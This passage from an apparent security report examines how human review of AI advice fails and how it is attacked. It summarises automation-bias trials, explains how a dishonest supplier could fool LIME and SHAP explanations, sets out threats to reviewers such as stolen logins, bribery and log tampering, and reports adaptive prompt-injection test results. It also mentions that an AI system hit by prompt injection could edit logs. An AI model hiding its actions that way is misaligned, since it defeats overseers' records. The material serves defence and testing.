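The software should distinguish between sources it couldn't find and sources it couldn't check because the database didn't respond. In the orthodontic test, 78 of the 500 answers would have counted as hallucinated only because a lookup failed. Some real sources, such as clinical guidelines, may also be missing from the databases. But Allaf and Ozcan manually checked 143 document identifiers from answers in which the software had verified no citations, and all 143 were fake.

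A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *Med-V1* (2026) examined citations that matched a record in PubMed, a database of medical research. In the common citation styles, between 45 and 53 per cent of the claims GPT-5 made with such citations were not even partly supported by the source. The software therefore needs to find the supporting passage and show it beside the claim. Checking for existence is even weaker protection with software packages, because an attacker can publish a package under a name the AI invented.

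False citations in the input can also mislead a model. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), adding a fabricated citation raised seven models' hallucination rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. A plant should therefore check the references in a contractor's report before the model reads it, and then check those in the model's answer.

These checks take time. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites another medical system, MedROAD V2, in which compulsory web searches cut the hallucination rate from about 10 to 3 per cent but made answers take three to five times as long. The delay is justified for a treatment plan that a doctor will read the next day, but probably not for a ward alarm.

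### When a second model helps

A second model can review the first model's advice and block what it thinks is wrong. Its value depends on how often the two fail together:

P(wrong advice passes) = P(first model wrong) × P(second model approves, given that the first is wrong)

If the first model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the second approves a tenth of those errors, users see wrong advice in 1 per cent of cases. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes and approves six-tenths of the errors, that rises to 6 per cent.

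Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In the orthodontic test, serious errors clustered on the same questions across all five models, with a correlation of 0.83 on a scale where 1 means that the question almost entirely determines the outcome. The scoring rules explain part of this, since most serious errors could occur only on questions with a planted falsehood. But an attacker would also plant falsehoods, so the result is a reason not to rely on another company's model as an independent check.

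Two models are especially likely to fail together if they read the same falsified record or retrieve the same false library page. Hu and Su combined the answers of four models, but this gave little protection because all four had read the same misleading text. On the low-confidence questions, the combination lost more accuracy than three of the four models did alone. Models can also fail together if they share a base model or have similar training data, or if the second model sees the first one's answer before forming its own.

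The second model should therefore work from different evidence where possible. For example, if the first model summarises a contractor's report on a bearing, the second could assess the bearing from the plant's own vibration records. If the models disagree, an engineer should look at the case. Agreement provides some reassurance, but the plant should still take an independent measurement before a dangerous decision.

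Published results for such checkers may be too optimistic. *MedFabric* (2026) argues that many tests give the checker the passage it needs, whereas in real use it has to find the evidence and often finds the wrong passage. Some tests also pair true statements written by people with false ones written by models, so a checker can score well by recognising the writing style. A buyer should ask for results from tests where the checker had to find its own evidence.

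### Withholding advice

When a check fails, the system should withhold the advice and tell the decision-maker why. For example, an engineer who sees "No prediction: this bearing type was not in the training data" knows to inspect the machine. The system can still show verified facts, such as the latest temperature and the date of the last repair, so the engineer has somewhere to start.

Software should not keep asking the same language model until an answer passes the checks. If each wrong answer has a 10 per cent chance of passing, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten wrong answers will pass. One retry may be reasonable after a formatting error, but if an answer breaks a safety rule, the software should send the case to a person.

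Attackers can also cause advice to be withheld on purpose, for instance by adding a fake reference to every report so that none passes the source check. The company should record which check withheld each piece of advice and who supplied the documents behind it. If half of the advice withheld in a week involves one contractor's reports, staff can investigate that contractor and assess its machines by hand while the system continues to advise on the rest.

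## Designing the human check and protecting it from attack

Wrong advice sometimes passes every automatic check, and then only the decision-maker can stop it. In experiments, doctors catch some wrong advice but miss a great deal of it, even in their own specialty. How much they catch depends partly on how the organisation designs the human check. An attacker can also attack this check through the explanations people read, the accounts they log in with, or the people themselves.

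### How often people catch wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

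| Readers | Ratings correct when the suggestion was correct | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, and a real product would make far fewer errors than the study's 12 in 40. It is hard to know how the high error rate affected the results. Frequent errors may have made the readers suspicious, in which case they would catch a smaller share of errors in a hospital where errors are rare.

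People also miss things when the system gives no warning. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without help. An attacker who suppresses a warning may therefore cause the reader to search less well than they would with no system at all.

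Labelling advice as machine-made probably won't solve this. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### A trial with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led in Pakistan. It first appeared as a preprint, and Sánchez, who accepted only peer-reviewed studies as evidence, includes it in his review. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

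Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

An adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects that affect the score. Suppose, for example, that the physicians given flawed advice happened to be more able, and would have scored 2.4 points higher than the other group on the same advice. Their score of 73.3 should then be compared with 87.3, not the other group's actual 84.9, which makes the gap 14.0 points. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily produce an imbalance of this size. The adjusted figure is usually the better estimate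 if the researchers chose the adjustments in advance, but the raw figure depends on fewer assumptions.

Both figures also understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases, only three of which had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the cases with errors was about 23 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest can't have been misled by advice they didn't read.

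On a second measure, which covered only each physician's leading diagnosis, the raw gap was 14.4 points (90.5 against 76.1) and the adjusted gap was 18.3. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, specified 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one, so these scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses.

Training did not make the physicians in this trial immune, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

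### When advice helps

Much larger trials provide evidence that advice can improve decisions. The biggest, MASAI, randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. Reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the live image, and in 40.4 per cent without it.

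Results are more mixed when the system suggests a diagnosis. In a trial with 50 American physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians gained little from a model that outperformed them.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3 per cent of consultations without the AI assistant and 74.6 per cent with it. The doctors working alone had no reference material, so the comparison favours the assistant. One author is also affiliated with the assistant's maker.

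The same study measured over-reliance unusually well because the software also generated advice in consultations where doctors couldn't see it. When the advice was wrong, 55.8 per cent of doctors' diagnoses matched it if they saw it, and 38.8 per cent matched it if they didn't. Much of the agreement with wrong advice therefore came from doctors and software making the same mistake independently. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that counts every shared error as automation bias will overstate the problem for ordinary errors. This may be less true of attacks, because an attacker can choose a wrong answer that few doctors would reach on their own.

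Sánchez suggests that people benefit most from advice they can easily check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as verification gets harder. If Sánchez is right, "high vibration at the outer bearing since Tuesday" would be better advice for the generator than "failure probable", because a technician would know where to put the meter.

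Whether advice helps on balance also depends on how often it is wrong. If correct advice raises the chance of a right decision by g and wrong advice lowers it by l, then advice helps overall as long as the share of wrong advice is below

g / (g + l)

If correct advice gains people 10 points and wrong advice loses them 30, the advice helps on average as long as less than a quarter of it is wrong. Most systems in use would meet that threshold, but an average benefit doesn't protect a patient whom an attacker has targeted.

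### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who has already written down a judgement can compare the advice with it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who reported that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. These features make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first.

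Having people record their own judgment before they see an AI's output does not fully protect them from its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients, first unaided, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved, while specialists did not improve significantly. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve and some got worse, even though they had already given their own diagnosis. All 28 followed the same sequence, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without the unaided diagnosis.

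Deciding before seeing the system's advice probably also makes good advice less effective. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly improved it if they came later. A novice who needs the help may lose more than she gains by deciding first. The measure suits experienced people making serious decisions and needn't apply to every case.

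The résumé company could add a blind rating step to the random sample described earlier. The software would mix the recruiter's 50 low-ranked applications with 50 high-ranked ones and show her the ranks and scores only after she had rated each application. The company would then know how often she agrees with the ranking when she can't see it, and how often she changes a rating once she can.

Unaided work also keeps people in practice. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI for routine use, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early warning, because it compares three months before with three months after, and other things may have changed. A similar loss of skill would still be a concern for a plant whose fallback is operators working without the model.

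### Showing evidence before the conclusion

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either with no advice or with advice from GPT-4 presented in one of three ways. The last column gives the share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that the radiologists adopted. Where it gives two figures, the lower is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct but its diagnosis was wrong.

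| Format | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranked list did worst, perhaps because a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from considering others. Step-by-step reasoning did best overall, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with it as with a bare answer. Part of its advantage arose because GPT-4 gave more correct answers in that format. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. The result therefore supports avoiding ranked lists where wrong advice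 is dangerous more strongly than it supports trusting written reasoning.

Also, nobody had altered the reasoning in this experiment to make it misleading. A language model's explanation of bearing vibration is more advice, while the sensor's vibration record is evidence. For the generator, the screen should show the readings and the last inspection first, then the warning, then any explanation. No experiment in Sánchez's review tests that order, but it takes almost no effort to adopt, and it lets an operator notice a contradiction before reading a persuasive explanation that dismisses it.

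### A warning light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more active measure in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged across three language models from different families.

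In the study, which appeared as a preprint in June 2026, physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because only it differed between good and bad recommendations.

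Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the trial to test whether the cues would reduce uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations, but the published result is an overall reasoning score. That score could rise because physicians rejected more bad advice or because a green light encouraged them to accept more good advice, and a security team cares mainly about the first effect.

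The researchers put the errors into the recommendation after the model had written it, so the three other models could presumably check it against a true description of the patient. If an attacker falsifies that description, all four models receive the same false record, and the traffic light may well turn green. A plant or hospital that adopts such a light should therefore base it on separate evidence where it can, and should protect the light as carefully as the advice, because people will look at the light first.

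### Reasons, planted errors and time

When people have to justify only their refusals, agreeing is easier. Sokol, a medical ethicist whom Sánchez cites, recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting as well as rejecting the system's advice on grounds other than the advice itself, and that they record the reason. None of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review tests whether this improves decisions, and everyone could easily end up just typing "agree". The narrower question of which fact from outside the system supports the decision is harder to answer without thinking. In the penicillin case, a nurse could write "patient confirms no allergies". Asking this for every routine case would frustrate staff, so it is best kept for decisions that are hard to reverse.

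Planted errors are the most useful measure on this list, because an organisation can use them to measure what its reviewers catch. Airport security software does something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. A hospital could take old cases with known outcomes, alter the AI's advice, and mix them into a radiologist's normal work. It should remove correct warnings as well as add false ones, given how readers performed when the AI missed a cancer.

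A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent, so it makes sense to pool a team's results. Pooling also keeps the results from being used against individuals.

The software must reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, and must block any action based on it. It should keep the list of planted errors in a separate store. If an intruder can mark his own false advice as a planted error, the software will tell reviewers who catch it that they passed a test, and nobody will investigate. Too many planted errors would teach reviewers to distrust good advice.

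People need time to check AI advice, but time alone isn't enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had 12.5 minutes per case and still followed the errors. Using advice also takes time. In the Spanish simulation, consultations lasted 10.7 per cent longer with the assistant. A manager who cuts staff assuming AI saves time may remove the time reviewers need to notice mistakes, and an attacker can use up that time by flooding them with false alarms. A screening service that saves as much reading time as MASAI did could instead use a tenth of the time saved to read a random sample without AI.

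### The right to disagree

A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. Sánchez calls this area of law unsettled. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has begun to receive claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors who expect blame either way will probably prefer to do what most of their colleagues do.

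Employers can make disagreeing with the AI as easy as agreeing with it, although they can't change the law. Both should take the same number of clicks. An operator should be able to stop a generator for an inspection without asking a manager who is judged on output. If she turns out to be wrong, reviewers should ask whether her reasons were good at the time. Few experiments on AI advice have studied these management practices so far.

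Sánchez proposes the rate at which operators disagree with the system as a safety indicator, but says that it needs testing first. The rate is ambiguous by itself, because an operator who rejects 2 per cent of warnings may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking them. The simplest way to tell is to plant errors and see whether the operator catches them. Setting a target for disagreement would be worse than not measuring it, since people can meet a target by rejecting advice at random.

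### Attacks on explanations

Fan and colleagues, whose attack rewrites only the explanation, recruited 205 participants from an American university and an online labour market. Each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

The researchers define the trust miscalibration gap for a question q and a style of explanation s as

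ΔT(q, s) = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign one

The adversarial explanation defends a wrong answer, and the benign one defends a right answer. If people could tell right answers from wrong ones, they would trust the adversarial explanation much less, and the gap would be strongly negative. Even a gap of zero means that they trust a wrong answer as much as a right one.

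In nearly two-thirds of ratings, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Average trust in these ratings was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of 0.06 that chance could easily produce. In the only about one-fifth of ratings where participants relied on their own knowledge, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

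The most persuasive explanations looked like expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy mostly did worse than neutral language. People were easier to mislead on medium and hard questions, where they would most want help. An attacker therefore doesn't need emotional appeals, and a reviewer trained to spot manipulative language would miss the more persuasive attacks.

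Participants never had to act on an answer, and their average rating of about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 is only slightly above the midpoint. If everyone rated an answer 4 or 5, perhaps nobody would act on it without checking. The average would be the same if half rated it 2 and half rated it 7, but then half of them might act on it unchecked. An operator who only half trusts a warning may also order an inspection because inspections are cheap. Attacks could therefore change decisions more or less often than these scores suggest, and only an experiment that records decisions can show how often they do.

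Attackers can manipulate explanations of predictive models as well. Feature attribution lists the inputs that contributed most to a score, such as "bearing temperature: 40 per cent". Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, work by changing a case's inputs many times and watching how the output responds. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), which Ditz and colleagues cite, Slack and colleagues exploited this. Applied to the résumé ranker, the method would work as follows:

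1. A dishonest supplier builds a model that ranks real applicants by postcode.
2. It adds a detector that recognises the artificial cases which the explanation method generates.
3. For those cases, the model ranks by years of experience.
4. The explanation method sees only the second behaviour, and tells the recruiter that experience decided the ranking.

Fan and colleagues' attacker only has to rewrite some text on its way to the screen, but this attack requires control of the model. The company could test for it with pairs of real applicants instead of artificial ones. If applicants with similar experience but different postcodes get very different scores, the software's explanation is false.

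Sánchez adds that such explanations are unreliable even without an attacker, because they only approximate what the model does and different methods can contradict each other. An explanation is best used to direct a person to something they can check. If the screen shows temperature as the cause of a warning, the operator should read the temperature gauge. If an explanation gives the operator nothing to check, leaving it out is probably safer.

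### Attacks on reviewers and their tools

Ditz and colleagues use the STRIDE threat-modelling method to analyse human oversight as a system with logins, data flows and weak points. They treat each of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight as something an attacker might try to destroy.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How an attacker can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do | Disable the review software, or secretly change how the model behaves |
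| Causal power | The ability to correct or stop the system | Cut the connection between the reviewer and the system |
| Self-control | Command of her own actions | Threaten her, or act in her name with a stolen login |
| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | Bribe her, or get an accomplice hired |

Attackers have reason to steal a reviewer's credentials because the account usually has wide powers. They can get the login by sending a message that imitates the IT department, or by intercepting it if remote access is badly protected. They can then approve their own false advice, and the approval looks like an ordinary human decision in the system. A physical security key for each reviewer would stop most of these thefts, and requiring a second approval through a separate device helps with the rest.

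**Altered logs.** An intruder or a bribed reviewer can hide a forbidden decision by editing the log. The AI system can do the same if it has permission to write to the logs and a prompt injection causes it to. Neither the AI system nor the reviewers should have that permission. The software can send a copy of each entry to an append-only store controlled by a different team.

Bribery and coercion can both lead a reviewer to approve something she shouldn't, but they call for different responses. Because a bribed reviewer wants to avoid detection, the organisation has to look for her through random second reviews and rules on conflicts of interest. A reviewer who has been threatened may want help and needs a safe way to ask for it. Ditz and colleagues recommend practising such situations and setting up a secure channel for reporting them.

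Random assignment makes bribery much less useful. Suppose an attacker has bribed two of a company's ten reviewers. If one randomly chosen reviewer decides each case, the attacker controls the decision in 20 per cent of cases. If two randomly chosen reviewers must agree, the chance that both have been bribed is 2/10 × 1/9, or about 2 per cent. This works only if the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's decision and reviewers can't choose which cases to take.

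**Outage of the review tools.** An attacker can flood the reviewers' network or crash their software while the AI system continues to run. Reviewers in a different building from the system may see that something is wrong but be unable to stop it. The organisation has to decide beforehand what happens to advice that nobody can review. For a dangerous decision, the software should hold the advice back and staff should switch to the fallback, even on a busy day.

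Ditz and colleagues list several general countermeasures: intrusion detection, encryption, filtering of hostile network traffic, documentation of the system's components and training data, training for reviewers, and red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks the system as a real attacker would. They call this a minimum and leave the question of how well these measures work for human oversight to later research. Nothing on the list directly stops a reviewer from editing her own record, which is why the separate log store matters. Ditz and colleagues also don't rank the threats in their model. They advise organisations to do this for their own systems, based on how easy each attack is and how much damage it could do. For most companies, stolen logins would probably come first, since criminals steal them every day for other purposes and bribery is expensive and risky.

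### Does human review only shift the blame?

Some critics think that human review does more for the organisation than for the people affected. Ditz and colleagues cite the best-known statement of this view, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so requiring a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the person at the screen is then held responsible instead of those who chose the system.

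The experiments give this argument a good deal of support, and so does a case from American hospitals. Hundreds of them used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been reviewing those alerts, but they saw one patient at a time and couldn't work out the model's miss rate that way. A hospital that blamed a nurse for a missed case would be blaming her for a fault that only the hospital or the supplier could have found.

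Reviewers can also make decisions worse by rejecting good advice. The physicians who used GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

There are still strong reasons to keep a human reviewer. Without one, all corrupted advice takes effect unless a later check catches it. In the mammogram experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the correct rating in 45.5 per cent of cases and inexperienced readers in about 20 per cent. Neither rate would protect an organisation well if human review were its only safeguard. Alongside other safeguards, review at the very experienced readers' rate is worth having, because it would nearly halve the number of wrong suggestions that get through.

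Those readers also had little evidence besides the image and the suggestion. People with independent evidence, such as a technician with a handheld meter, should do better. How much better is unknown, because the experiments have mostly given participants only a screen.

Green's objection is therefore strongest against human review that is required but not carried out in any meaningful way. An organisation can answer it by measuring which errors its reviewers catch and accepting responsibility for those they couldn't have caught. The reviewer is responsible for judging honestly on the evidence she had, while her employer is responsible for that evidence, the time she was given, the choice of system and the system's overall error rate. If the employer can't give her the evidence and time she needs, it should stop describing her as a safeguard and secure the system as one that makes the decision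 itself.

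## Testing, monitoring and responding to incidents

If an organisation relies on people to catch corrupted advice, it can learn how often they catch it only by testing the people and the software together. It needs to test them before the system goes into use and again afterwards, because attackers find new methods and people's habits change.

### Three stages of acceptance testing

Organisations use acceptance testing to decide whether a system is fit to use. Microsoft advises them to formally define the criteria for passing and to test in an environment that closely resembles the final one. Setting the criteria in writing beforehand matters most when a project is late, because a team without them will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

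Testing starts with the components. For the generator model, testers send an impossible vibration reading and change one byte of the signed model file to see whether the software rejects each one. They also cut the sensor feed to confirm that the screen shows "no prediction", and check that the log records each event. These tests take little effort, and software can repeat them after every update.

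Next, testers try each attack listed in the threat map and count how often wrong advice reaches the screen. No operator takes part, so testers can run thousands of attempts.

In the last stage, operators use the system in a simulation with no connection to real equipment while testers attack it. The operators work a normal shift with a normal caseload. They know the exercise includes attacks, but not when. If an operator asks for a handheld vibration reading, a tester supplies one. In some attacks, the testers should also falsify the other instruments' readings and the maintenance log.

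For industrial plant, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on dedicated test infrastructure, where simple tests allow quick changes. Operators then move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and finally to production. The simulation with operators should take place before the move to production.

NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes a similar sequence of model testing, red teaming and field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot of the programme that evaluated seven applications from five organisations on everyday tasks such as meal planning. ARIA's field tests examine regular use, so a security team would have to add attacks to them.

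The timing of attacks in a drill affects the result. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) models a person whose trust rises after good advice and falls after bad. In the model, the second of two consecutive attacks tends to fail because the person has stopped relying on the system, but both can succeed if enough good advice comes between them for trust to recover. The users were simulated, but the finding is still a good reason to begin a drill with a long run of correct advice and to spread the attacks out. A drill that packs ten attacks into an hour would probably make operators look better at resisting them than they are.

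### Why wrong decisions are the figure that counts

Suppose a company tests two maintenance systems with 200 simulated attacks each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that corrupted the advice | 80 of 200 (40%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Corrupted advice that operators followed | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Decision-level attack success | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

System A leads to a third as many wrong decisions as System B, although it gives corrupted advice more than twice as often. System A's warnings identify the bearing to check, while System B's show only a score. A company that tested only the software would compare the rates of corrupted advice and buy System B.

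Some of these decisions might have been wrong without any attack, so other operators should handle the same cases with the original advice. If they make the same mistake in 3 of the 200 cases, the attacks probably caused about 5 of System A's 8 wrong decisions.

Researchers seldom measure this. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They narrowed the list with keywords and automatic text comparison before reading any papers, so they may have missed some. Still, a buyer should expect a supplier's figures to cover only wrong advice, and plan to run the last stage itself.

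### What a clean result proves

Suppose the operators make no wrong decisions in 60 simulated attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

The probability of a clean result equals 0.05 when the success rate, p, is about 0.049. The test therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 5 per cent on the success rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20.

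Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. The rule of three, a shortcut, puts the upper bound on the rate at 3/n for n patients, which is 5 per cent when n is 60. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding no events doesn't prove that a treatment is harmless. It also suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, a question that is equally useful for security tests.

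A plant facing ten attempts a year can tolerate a success rate of only one in a thousand, as calculated earlier. To show that it meets this limit, it would need about 3,000 attacks without a wrong decision, which is more than any plant can put its operators through. It can instead estimate how often attacks corrupt the advice and how often operators follow corrupted advice, then multiply the two rates. If 30 of 3,000 automated attacks corrupt the advice, and operators follow 12 of 60 pieces of corrupted advice in the simulation, the estimated success rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500. This works only if the corrupted advice in the simulation is as hard to spot as the advice corrupted in the automated test.

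The 60 attacks must also be independent. If testers had six ideas and reworded each one ten times, the test may provide little more evidence than six attempts would, which would put the upper bound at about 39 per cent. The upper bound is also higher for small groups within a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only 12 of the 60 attacks took place on the night shift, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 22 per cent for that shift.

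Above all, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 100 scenarios with its external defences switched off. Three weaker models, used as attackers, broke none of the scenarios with up to 150 attempts at each, which would suggest an upper bound of about 3 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking itself, broke 13 within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. The attacks tried to make the model use an unrelated tool, so these rates don't apply to slanted advice. But they show that a correctly calculated bound can be far too low when the real attacker is stronger than the one in the test.

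### Representing attackers who adapt

A test should specify what the attacker knows, how many attempts he gets and what he sees after each one. For the résumé ranker, testers could reasonably assume a coaching firm that has an account with the same supplier, sees exact scores and can make several hundred attempts. For the generator, they might assume an intruder who has copied the model, the warning threshold and the plausibility checks. A test that assumes a less knowledgeable attacker is easier to pass, so the company should be able to explain why a real attacker couldn't learn more.

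Testers can save money by starting with simple attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a three-stage test: an existing attack, then rewritten versions that look less like instructions, then ten rounds in which a language model adapts the attack to the defence. One defence, the Sanitizer, had no notable failures until the last stage. Ten rounds may be too few, however. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, two commercial models leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and a third did so after more than ten.

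The attacker in a test should also be able to reuse methods that worked. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, a strong attacker who started afresh each time failed in 35 per cent of scenarios. When the attacker could save successful methods and reuse them in later scenarios, the failure rate fell to 5 per cent. A test that resets after each case therefore underestimates a criminal who attacks the same system repeatedly.

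In the simulation with operators, the testers can adapt to people as well. If operators catch false temperature readings by glancing at a certain gauge, the testers should falsify that gauge next. They should then run the final count with operators who haven't seen the earlier rounds.

The company should retest after any change to the model, its standing instructions, the warning threshold, the library's sources or the layout of the screen. It should also retest after a change in staffing, because an operator with twice as many cases has half as much time to check each one. For a minor change, repeating every attack that has worked before may be enough, but testers need to devise new attacks for a new model.

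A system that hasn't changed also needs retesting, perhaps once or twice a year, because better attack tools can make earlier results out of date. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 76 per cent of scenarios when the attacker was an older model, and in 34 per cent when it was Gemini 4 Argon.

### What to log

For every case, the log should contain:

- the inputs, and who or what supplied them
- the documents the system retrieved
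- the versions of the model, threshold and standing instructions
- the advice exactly as the screen showed it
- the person's decision, when they made it, and any evidence they recorded
- the outcome, once someone knows it

These records usually sit in different systems, so each case needs one number that appears in all of them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists fragmented logs as a common obstacle. Microsoft recommends giving a model a new version number each time it is trained, because investigators may otherwise be unable to find the model involved in an incident.

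How long a company keeps its logs should depend on how long outcomes take to become known. A month is enough to learn whether a generator failed within 30 days, but an employer may need a year to judge a recruit. The logs also hold personal data that an intruder would want to steal, so the company should restrict access to them and delete them on schedule.

CISA and ASD's ACSC give a worked example of how to monitor a predictive maintenance system that recommends when to take equipment out of service. The system has read-only access to plant data. A statistical method is used to detect outliers in the predicted downtime, and staff see the results on a dashboard, ideally within the operators' existing displays. An audit trail records the time, inputs and outputs. Red teams regularly attack the system, and network rules limit where it can send data.

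This is a good starting point for any advisory system, but the example's audit trail doesn't record what the operators decided. A plant that copied it exactly could find out that the system had given wrong advice, but not who had acted on it.

### Reading the signs

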